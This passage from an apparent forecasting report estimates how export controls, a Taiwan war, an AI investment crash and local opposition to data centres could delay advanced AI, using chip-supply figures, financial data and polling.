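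### Did the controls make China stronger?

Critics of the export controls say chip shortages led Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and gave China a reason to build its own. Gupta and Reddie point out that DeepSeek trained R1 and Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with the controls. They conclude that fixed limits on hardware don't reliably stop rivals from developing dangerous capabilities.

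Amodei, who supports export controls, disputes the usual interpretation of DeepSeek's success. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he accepts that DeepSeek made important innovations but says its costs were in line with the existing trend. The cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a company that matched a rival's model six months later would expect to pay half as much, and a year later a quarter as much, even without a chip shortage.

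That reply weakens the claim that controls caused the savings. Controls may still have caused some of them, since engineers with slow connections between chips have a stronger reason to reduce the data they send. But American companies can use the same methods once someone publishes them, and they have more chips to use them on, so greater efficiency doesn't cancel the disadvantage.

The argument that export controls help China build its own chip industry is stronger over a longer period. China supported the industry before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept worse local chips, and those sales pay for better designs and factories. If advanced AI arrives before 2030, China will probably have lost more compute from the controls than it has gained from new factories. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the gains could be larger than the losses. Washington's frequent changes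 of policy may have served American interests poorly, because they encouraged Chinese production while still letting many foreign chips through.

The controls began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so there is too little earlier record of competition between chatbots to compare China's lag before and after. A rough calculation shows what size of effect is plausible. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from chips and threefold from methods. If Chinese developers get methods on time but have a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have, they fall 6.7 months behind, which could explain the whole seven-month gap. Having half the compute would explain a little over three months of it.

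The controls move chips from one country to another more than they reduce the world's supply. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the November rule would not reduce its overall revenue, because other customers were waiting for chips. Many of those customers are American. The January licences had required that exports to China not reduce production capacity for American buyers.

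### The effect on each date

A pause at one American company would probably delay the milestone worldwide by weeks. A year-long halt by every American company would probably delay it by eight months to a little over a year, as long as the United States still had more research capacity than China when its companies restarted. If they never restarted, the delay might be six to 19 months. This range uses the middle three rows of the table because Gan's main calibration seems to underestimate Chinese research and the assumption of full equality overestimates it. Export controls have probably changed the worldwide date by no more than a few weeks, and may have made it earlier, because they leave more chips for the companies closest to the milestone.

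The date when advanced AI arrives in the United States depends most on American limits, because the country has no stronger developer to learn from. An indefinite American halt would delay it indefinitely. Export controls on chips probably bring the date slightly forward by leaving more chips in the country, although losing Chinese revenue could eventually slow chip development.

Export controls have probably delayed China by three to seven months so far, and strict enforcement of the rental rule could add to that. The effect of an American halt is much less certain. In Gan's main calibration, China would reach TED-AI around month 28 if the United States kept going and in month 48 if the United States stopped for good at the Automated Coder, a delay of about 20 months. If China relied entirely on its own research, an American halt wouldn't delay it at all.

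## What would a war over Taiwan or another global crisis do?

A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips. Unlike export controls, which mainly move chips from one country to another, a war would reduce the total. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a two-year loss of supply might delay advanced AI by only roughly eight to 15 months. By contrast, neither Covid-19 nor the 2026 conflict in West Asia has visibly slowed the development of frontier models.

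### Taiwan's share of AI chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips but pay TSMC to make them. Huawei relies on a separate Chinese supply chain, which produced about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Estimates of Taiwan's share depend on which chips are counted. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts it at about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculations. Taipei Times (2023) reported a forecast that Taiwan's share would fall from 80% to 66% by 2026, but that forecast covered a wider range of chips, including older designs, so the 90% figure is the better guide for AI.

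TSMC makes the logic chips, then joins them to stacks of fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's capacity for the main packaging method in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Phones and other products used most of the rest. Factories outside Taiwan that made a tenth of the world's advanced logic could have met most of AI's demand for it that year, if phone makers had given up their share. AI probably uses a larger share of advanced logic now, and not every factory can make every chip.

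Packaging would be harder to replace. 赵 reported in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* in July 2026 that TSMC packages chips at six locations across Taiwan. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor had signed a ten-year agreement that includes two plants in Arizona, but had only applied for a building permit for the first. Until plants like these open, a logic chip made in Arizona may still have to cross the Pacific to be packaged before it can be used.

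### What other factories could replace

TSMC's first Arizona factory has mass-produced fairly advanced chips since late 2024 (UDN, *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州*) and already makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors (BOL News, *Trump to headline TSMC's next expansion Phoenix operations event in Arizona*). The second factory should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC plans to move equipment into a third that September and has begun preparing the site for a fourth (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

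But TSMC is expanding faster at home. It has 13 plants in development in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of U.S. demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, which Taiwan has called impossible. Joe Stockunas, head of the industry association SEMI's American branch, thinks the United States could have 40% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, but probably not until the end of the 2030s (UDN's *SEMI美洲總裁：美最先進半導體占比至2030年代末上看4成*).

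Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC. Google has considered Intel's packaging for AI chips due around 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here’s Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI’s Explosive Growth* (2026). But to move a chip from TSMC to either company, engineers would have to adapt the design to a different manufacturing process, make new masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and then raise the share of chips that work. That could easily take a year, and Samsung and Intel would still have contracts with other customers.

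An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware warns that a regional war might also cut off South Korea. Samsung makes many of its advanced chips there, and Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the three main suppliers of the memory in AI chips. Without that memory, Arizona's factories couldn't supply many finished AI chips even at full capacity.

### From inspections to missile strikes

China could put pressure on Taiwan in several ways, and they would affect chip supply very differently. The recovery times below are rough judgments.

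| Event | Factories in Taiwan | Chip exports | Recovery once it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, in which China's coastguard inspects or turns back ships | Keep running | Some delays, but AI chips are light and can leave by air | Weeks |
| Blockade, in which Chinese forces close sea and air routes | Run short of fuel, chemicals and spare parts | Nearly stop | Months |
| Invasion | Shut down as staff flee, power fails or engineers disable machines | Stop | Years |
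| Missile strikes on factories | Lose buildings and equipment | Stop at the sites hit | Years |

Taiwan imports almost all its energy, so a blockade could shut down its chip factories without damaging them. Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026) argues that pressure short of invasion would be harder to respond to than an invasion and could last for months before investors agreed on how serious it was. Chip buyers might therefore wait too long to look for other suppliers.

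An invasion would probably not give China working chip factories. TSMC can remotely disable the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML, a Dutch company, could replace them. Fortune (2023) describes a proposal by American strategists, published in a US Army War College journal, to threaten to destroy TSMC's plants so that Beijing would see less to gain from a war.

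The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research organisation, estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cost the world $2.7 trillion and reduce global output by 2.8% in the first year, while a full-scale conflict would cost $10 trillion (Vision of Humanity). Tom's Hardware reports a Taiwanese researcher's claim that a single missile aimed at the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major plants, could cut global GDP by 6–10%. That claim seems implausible, because even the low end is more than twice the estimated loss from a blockade of the whole island.

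### Installed chips and new chips

A blockade or war would stop the flow of new chips but leave most of the chips already installed intact. If the world's installed AI compute doubles every year from a starting level of 1, companies would add 1 unit in the first year and 2 in the second, for a total of 4. If a war removes 90% of new supply, they would add only 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 1.3. Without the war, compute would have reached 1.3 in four and a half months, so after two years the world would be about 19 months behind.

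Depending on their condition, the factories might then return to the output they would have had without the war, or restart at the level they had reached when it began.

| Years since the war began | No war | Output returns to its old path after two years | Output restarts where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.3 | 4.3 |
| Delay after four years | None | 3 months | 23 months |

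In the first case, almost all the lost time is recovered, because more chips are made each year than in all previous years combined. That would require chipmakers to keep expanding during the war, which they could do outside Taiwan but hardly in Taiwan under a blockade. If the war destroyed factories, the result would be closer to the second case, and even that may be optimistic.

Real growth has been faster than in the example. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, compute would grow to nine times its starting level in two years. The same loss would leave it at 1.8 times instead, about 18 months behind.

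Existing chips would stay useful for a while. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Companies usually stop training frontier models on a chip because better ones have arrived, so they would use old chips for longer in a shortage. Frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so they could also take chips from other users. In the example, a developer that doubled its share of compute would gain as much as it normally would from a year of growth.

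A 19-month delay in compute delays advanced AI by less than 19 months, because methods keep improving. Suppose compute doubles yearly and methods double in efficiency every eight months, an estimate that Carlsmith cites. Effective compute then doubles five times in two years. If 90% of new chips are missing over those two years, it doubles only 3.4 times, and making up the difference at the normal pace takes about eight months. If the shortage also halves progress on methods, because researchers have fewer chips for experiments, the delay is about 15 months. It would be longer if chip production took years to recover.

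### How long would recovery take?

Published estimates of how long recovery would take range from 20 months to 15 years, partly because they measure different things. The shortest, cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, is for other companies to catch up with TSMC. Companies that matched its technology would still need time to match its volume. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* estimates that one advanced factory can cost over $20 billion and take three to five years to become operational, if the builders have enough workers and equipment. That fits TSMC's record in Arizona, where it announced its plans in 2020 and began mass production in late 2024.

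ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* gives the longest estimate. It predicts that losing Taiwan's whole chip industry would reduce global production to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years, and that replacing it would cost trillions of dollars. This prediction is probably much too pessimistic for AI. It was made in 2022, before TSMC produced anything in Arizona, and it covers chips of every kind. AI companies could outbid most other buyers for the remaining capacity.

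Emergency spending would speed up efforts to restore chip production, as it sped up work on penicillin. Equipment makers could send machines meant for Taiwan's 13 new plants to other countries. But much of TSMC's advantage comes from its engineers' experience, and few might be able to leave. If Taiwan's factories were destroyed, AI chip production might take two to four years to return to its pre-war level, and much longer to reach the level it would have reached without a war.

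### How likely is a war?

Users of the forecasting platform Manifold put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, in forecasts that probably date from around the start of 2026. These figures imply a risk of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029 if there is no invasion before then. According to the forum post that quotes them, the 2027 figure is a bit high.

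American officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times on 1 October. President Xi Jinping told his forces to be ready by 2027, which did not mean they would attack then. Corruption investigations have since left the seven-member commission that runs China's armed forces with only two active members, including Xi. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If the governing party wins again, the officials expect the danger to rise. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, also thinks many observers overstate the risk.

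The officials spoke anonymously, and their assessment covers an invasion, not a blockade. China imported 15.8% more crude oil in the first two months of 2026 than a year earlier, which Invezz treats as preparation for a crisis over Taiwan. The increase is weak evidence of that, because the looming war in the Gulf gave any large oil importer a reason to stockpile.

A reasonable estimate is a 10–15% chance that China invades Taiwan by the end of 2030, and perhaps another 5–10% chance that it doesn't invade but imposes a blockade that stops most chip exports for months. If either event delayed AI progress by a year on average, the combined risk would push back the mean date of a milestone expected after 2030 by two or three months.

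*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that such a war could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, before the American or Chinese government takes advanced AI seriously. Xi is in his seventies and may want unification as his legacy, and China's leaders may fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken their position. In *AI 2027*, China considers attacking Taiwan only in response to the American lead in compute. The post is right that forecasters should state whether they have allowed for such a war, but its argument about timing is weaker now that forecasters expect advanced AI sooner and the two governments have opened talks about AI.

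AI could also cause a war. Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do using only missiles. If so, the risk of war would rise as advanced AI got closer. But a strike that late would delay AI less, because the leading American companies would already have most of the chips they needed.

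### Could a war speed AI up?

Armed forces would want AI to guide drones, analyse intelligence and attack computer networks, and governments would pay for it. Governments could also suspend safety reviews, copyright claims and requirements for environmental permits, much as the American government relaxed antitrust rules for penicillin makers. But in a war over Taiwan, chips would be the scarcest resource, and no government could buy many more for at least a year.

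Governments could reassign existing chips much faster. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, so Washington would need to direct only a few firms. In the example above, doubling the compute available to frontier developers would gain them about five months of progress. That would offset more than half of the eight-month delay but only a third of the 15-month one. Military users would compete for the same chips, and an enemy might attack the data centres.

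A war scare could speed up AI more than a war would. If China threatened Taiwan for years without cutting off its chip exports, Western governments would have reason to fund AI and new chip factories while TSMC kept supplying chips.

A war could also change who leads in AI. According to the forum post, the United States might keep its advantage because China also depends on Taiwanese chips and would lose access to American ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. An enforced wartime embargo could stop much of that smuggling, though China would keep the chips it already had. But China might demand better access to TSMC's chips or ASML's machines in a peace settlement, and an American government that underestimated AI might agree.

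### Energy shocks, pandemics and catastrophes

The conflict in West Asia in 2026 raised energy prices, and attackers struck data centres in the region. Chip supply shows no sign of a slowdown, although a column in Financial Express (2026) predicted in April that the conflict would slow AI in the short term. In October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the compute in AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. The total computing power of Google's AI chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, and TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41% higher than a year earlier.

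Higher electricity prices would have a fairly small effect on AI, because chips cost so much more than the power they use. A chip that draws 1,000 watts all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour uses about $700 of electricity. If the chip cost $34,000 and lasts four years, doubling the price of power raises the combined yearly cost of the chip and its power by about 8%, ignoring cooling. A shortage of electricity would do far more harm, since chips can't run without power.

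Shortages of materials could also slow chipmaking. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, and exports it through the Strait of Hormuz. China dominates the supply of rare earths, and TSMC has begun looking for equipment that needs less of them. Factories can often find substitutes or draw on stocks, so a shortage of one material would probably delay chip production by weeks or months.

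The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, despite Covid-19 and the chip shortage that followed. The shortage affected 169 industries and may have reduced GDP growth by 0.5–1 percentage points, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate reported by ChinaTalk. AI developers needed relatively few chips at the time, and most of their staff could work from home. They now buy so many chips that a similar shortage would hurt them more. A much deadlier pandemic could also keep technicians away from chip factories and power stations, which need staff on site.

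A large nuclear war could destroy data centres, power grids and chip factories on several continents, and survivors would have more urgent uses for what was left. If the risk of such a war is 0.5% a year and it would delay advanced AI by 30 years, the mean date for a milestone five years away moves back by about nine months, while the median hardly moves.

A disaster caused by AI could provoke a crackdown even if it damaged no factories. An accident that killed many people might persuade Washington to order the year-long halt it now rejects. Or the government might take over the most dangerous work and continue it in secret. Such accidents become more likely as models grow more capable, so a halt would probably come late, when each month of it would delay advanced AI more.

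## Would an investment crash delay AI?

An investment crash would take away much of the money that buys chips, though the factories that make them would remain. If spending on AI infrastructure fell sharply for two years, advanced AI might arrive two months to a little over a year late. The delay would be shorter if AI were already doing much of the research. The largest technology companies could keep building from their own income, so a crash would first hurt companies that depend on lenders and new investors.

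### Who pays for the build-out?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Some of Amazon's share pays for things other than computing, such as warehouses.

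Until recently, these companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. Over the past twelve months, their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*).

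Borrowing covers much of the gap. By October 2026, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, had counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that other totals differ because they cover different kinds of deals. The Fed also estimates that large technology companies have over $3 trillion of other obligations, such as future leases, long-term contracts and guarantees. These aren't directly comparable with debt, because most of the payments are due years away and a guarantee costs nothing unless another company fails to pay.

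The leading AI developers depend on outside money to different degrees. OpenAI's figures below come from leaks reported in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The Financial Times confirmed the 2025 revenue using audited figures. Anthropic's results come from its share prospectus, reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

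| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Cash burned | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | –$20.9 billion | $8 billion | Leaked, revenue confirmed |
| OpenAI, January–March 2026 | $5.7 billion | –$9.3 billion | $3.7 billion | Leaked |
| OpenAI, all of 2026 | $35 billion | — | $45 billion | Leaked forecast |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $11.5 billion | +$1.0 billion | — | Company filing, normally unaudited |
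| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | — | Company filing, normally unaudited |

OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities in the spring. If it raised nothing more, it would have about $32 billion left at the end of 2026 under the forecast, less than the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027. It is seeking new funding, and would suffer more than its main rivals if investors stopped providing money.

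Anthropic is better protected. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its listing on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion from the public, nearly all of it for the company, and $26 billion from other companies, including several of its suppliers. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but only $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Anthropic could therefore survive a year or two without new investors, though it needs much more revenue to meet its later commitments.

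Anthropic's Nasdaq listing succeeded during a sell-off, which suggests that money is still available for a leading developer. But its price was sensitive to the market. Prospective buyers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion in early October. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell 6.4% in one day in November.

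### From falling shares to slower research

A crash would reach AI research in several steps. The times below are rough judgments.

1. Share prices fall or loans become dearer within days or weeks. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost over $4 trillion in value before partly recovering, as World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (2026) reports. Some borrowers have already shelved bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.
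2. Companies postpone or cancel data centres over the next one to six months, starting with the weakest borrowers. At the end of November, insuring $10 million of debt owed by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cost $2.3 million up front plus $500,000 a year.
3. Compute grows more slowly after six to eighteen months. Until then, suppliers deliver chips that customers have already ordered, and builders finish sites that are nearly complete. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments in September, although a buyer in trouble can try to renegotiate.
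4. Developers run fewer experiments. Those with plenty of cash can wait until compute runs short, but a developer that needs money may switch chips from research to paying customers within weeks.
5. New models turn out weaker than they would have been, three to nine months after the experiments or training runs that developers gave up.

The fourth step could come early because research uses so much of a developer's compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of that went to paid use, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Training, research and free users accounted for most of the rest.

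A crash would take about one to two years to slow AI progress at companies that don't run short of cash. A crash in early 2027 would therefore do little to delay an Automated Coder due late that year, when Kokotajlo expects it, but it could easily delay one due in 2030.

The largest companies might not have to cut their spending much. Bank of America estimates that they could spend up to $1,163 billion on capital expenditure in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). This implies that their own operations would bring in about $1 trillion, enough to pay for 86% of the plan without borrowing and more than the four companies above are spending this year.

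That calculation assumes their ordinary business holds up. A recession would reduce their advertising and cloud revenue, some of which comes from the AI developers they fund. Fed governor Michael Barr calls this circular financing. Large technology companies and chip designers have invested over $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which spend the money on chips and computing from the same investors (Asianet Newsable, *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*). If the start-ups fail, their investors lose sales as well as the money they invested.

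Even companies that can afford to spend may choose not to. Alphabet's shares fell over 12% after its third-quarter results, and shareholders who expect a bust may press managers to save cash. Oracle has less choice because its finances are weaker. In July the rating agency Moody's put it only two notches above junk, but considered the balance sheets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft very strong, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026).

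### A two-year fall in spending

As in the Taiwan example, suppose the world's AI compute would normally double every year, from 1 unit to 4 in two years.

In a moderate crash, they spend half of what they had planned in both years. If the plan for 2027 was $1 trillion, they spend $500 billion, about a third less than in 2026. They add 1.5 units instead of 3, so compute reaches 2.5 after two years. It would normally have reached that level in 16 months, so it is eight months behind.

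In a severe crash, spending falls to half its 2026 level, or about $365 billion a year. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, compute reaches only 1.84 units and is 13 months behind.

How long a crash would delay AI depends on what drives progress. The table shows the delay for a milestone that was 18 months away when the crash began, assuming that compute grows at its old rate after the crash.

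| Assumption about research | Moderate crash | Severe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Progress follows the growth of compute | 8 months | 13 months |
| AI labour makes up for the lost experiments | 4 months | 7 months |
| AI does most of the research and keeps improving methods on existing chips | 2 months | 3 months |

The top row uses the model by Whitfill and colleagues. The middle row uses the same model but assumes methods keep improving at their usual pace, so the crash affects only the size of training runs and the delay is about half as long. The bottom row uses Gan's equation, in which a chip shortage slows research but doesn't stop it, even if no new chips arrive.

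The bottom row applies only if the crash begins after AI can do most of the research. AI already speeds up research, but developers still need people and experiments, so the middle row is probably the best guide for a crash in the next year or two.

These figures also assume that AI developers keep their usual share of the world's compute. A developer that switched half its research chips to serving paying customers would lose another year's growth in research compute. But bankrupt companies would sell or rent out their chips cheaply, so surviving developers could get more compute for each dollar.

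### What earlier crashes did to technology

The Fed compares the AI build-out with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Barr said in November that the largest AI companies' capital spending and debt had not yet exceeded the levels of that boom but might soon. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. The Nasdaq Composite index then fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and large network owners such as Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt.

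The internet kept improving anyway. About 3% of American adults had broadband at home in 2000, and 42% had it by early 2006. Computer chips got faster at roughly their usual pace. New owners bought fibre networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build, which made it cheap to send data over long distances. YouTube, founded in 2005, and Netflix's streaming service, launched in 2007, both relied on cheap bandwidth.

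The crash probably slowed the development of better networks while making the existing, overbuilt ones cheaper to use. Lucent and Nortel, two leading makers of network equipment, cut well over half their staff, including many researchers. Network owners put off buying faster optical equipment because they could use spare fibre instead.

An AI crash could also leave cheap capacity behind, but much of it wouldn't last as long as fibre, which stays useful for decades. Alphabet says servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure and generally last six years, while its data centres last seven to 40 years. But cheap chips could do more for technical progress than cheap fibre did, because researchers can use them to develop better AI.

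AI has had two funding collapses, often called AI winters. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end most of its support for AI research. The American military also cut funding for projects with disappointing results, such as speech recognition. Research continued on a smaller scale. During the 1970s, scientists at Stanford developed MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for blood infections, and other groups developed the statistical methods that later dominated speech recognition.

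The second collapse began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers failed because ordinary workstations had become as fast and cost less. Companies also found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain. The leftover machines were of little use, but technical progress again continued. In 1989 researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and IBM was developing machine translation that learned from examples.

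These winters probably delayed AI less than the loss of funding suggests, because AI was limited mainly by computing power. Businesses, scientists and gamers kept buying faster computers, so computing power kept improving whether or not anyone funded AI. Today a crash in AI would also reduce the money for developing better chips, so it could delay AI more than the past winters did.

### Bust or continued boom?

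Those who expect a bust argue that companies are building more than AI can pay for. A column in Financial Express argued in April that each large company is investing as if its own AI will dominate, although only a few can, so most of the investments will lose money. It treated Microsoft's pause in some construction as a sign of weak demand. The investment strategist Mark Malek thinks even a moderate slowdown in construction or revenue could trigger a financial market shock, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026).

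The asset manager Invesco expected in September that any setback to the boom would be short. It argues that current models are useful enough to justify more adoption, and that falling costs will attract more users even if the best models improve more slowly. Invesco sells investments, so it has a reason to reassure clients, but it does say that slower growth in demand for compute would change its mind. It also accepts that a lasting slowdown in model development could leave too many data centres, so a deliberate pause could help cause a crash.

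The record since April favours the optimists. Capital expenditure has kept rising, and when Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion in October, it blamed late deliveries by outside suppliers. In February OpenAI expected $62 billion of revenue in 2027 (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, 2026), and it now expects $105 billion. But over the same months its forecast for cash burn in 2026 rose from $25 billion to $45 billion. Higher demand will prevent a bust only if customers eventually pay more than it costs to serve them and develop new models.

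Several signs would help to show which side is right:

- Rents for older chips would fall sharply in a glut. Invesco considered rents for Nvidia's H100 healthy in September.
- AI revenue would grow more slowly than the bills for compute. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year.
- Weak borrowers would fail to replace loans that mature between 2027 and 2029, as Moody's has warned.
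- Large companies would cut spending because they lacked customers, not because they lacked chips or power.

No published forecast gives a direct probability for an AI investment crash. In the Fed's autumn survey, 87% of financial contacts named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring, but only 23 people answered and the survey didn't ask how likely a crash was. Prices for debt insurance in October implied a more than 20% chance that Oracle would default within five years, compared with about 16% for SpaceX and more than 7% for Nvidia, according to Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Hammers Tech Debt as Traders Rush to Reprice Risk*. These figures probably overstate the risk of default, because sellers of insurance charge extra for bearing that risk. They also don't measure the risk of a crash, since investment can collapse without any of these companies defaulting.

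A reasonable guess is a 25% chance of a moderate crash by the end of 2029 and a further 5–10% chance of a severe one. If a moderate crash delayed a milestone expected in the early 2030s by four months and a severe one delayed it by seven, these risks would make the milestone's mean date one or two months later.

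## Can public opposition and power permits hold back data centres?

Developers with plenty of money still need land, permits and electricity, and many American communities now refuse to provide them. Opposition has stopped individual data centres, and in August 2026 it led Texas to halt new grid approvals. Developers can often build elsewhere or generate their own power, so opposition has probably delayed the growth of American compute by only a few weeks so far. The delay could reach several months if many states blocked new data centres at once, because places with enough spare power are already scarce.

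### Dislike and political priority

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed a data centre in their area to support AI, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant nearby.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a similar question at about the same time and found only 49% opposed. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, while Gallup offered no middle option, which probably explains much of the gap. Annenberg's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition had risen to 61% in a survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July.

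Opinions of AI itself hardly changed between the two Annenberg surveys. In the summer, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one. 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Frequent users of AI were more optimistic about it than people who never used it, but 60% of frequent users still opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users.

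People object to data centres for several reasons. Half of the opponents in a follow-up Gallup survey mentioned the use of water, energy or other resources. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 28% raised environmental concerns and 13% cited distrust of AI or its industry. A developer can address some objections by paying for power lines or using less water, but can do little for someone who objects to AI.

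Opposition also depends on distance. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a New Jersey poll in which voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Many people apparently accept data centres but don't want to live near one, so local opposition doesn't imply support for a national limit.

Estimates of how much voters care about data centres vary even more. In the NBC News exit poll in November, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*, 42% of registered voters said limiting construction was very important or their most important issue. But when the polling company TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters for their single most important issue, only 3% named data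 centres. OpenAI paid for that survey and had an interest in a low number.

An experiment in TrueDot's survey helps explain the disagreement. TrueDot asked a random half of respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Data centres therefore seem to be widely disliked but a low priority for most voters, well behind the cost of living.

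### What the November elections showed

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. Lundry counts 46 wins in 47 measures. Much of the difference comes from Maine, where Lundry counts seven moratoriums and Bonatesta three.

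The results are weaker evidence of national opinion than those totals suggest. Voters cast only about 260,000 votes on Lundry's 47 measures. In an earlier count, citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*), so the votes took place mostly where opponents were already organised. In addition, nine of Bonatesta's 40 results were advisory.

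But 17 were full or partial bans. Many of the partial bans apply to sites of 25 megawatts or more, and a site for training frontier models can use hundreds. These towns have ruled out frontier data centres while still allowing smaller ones.

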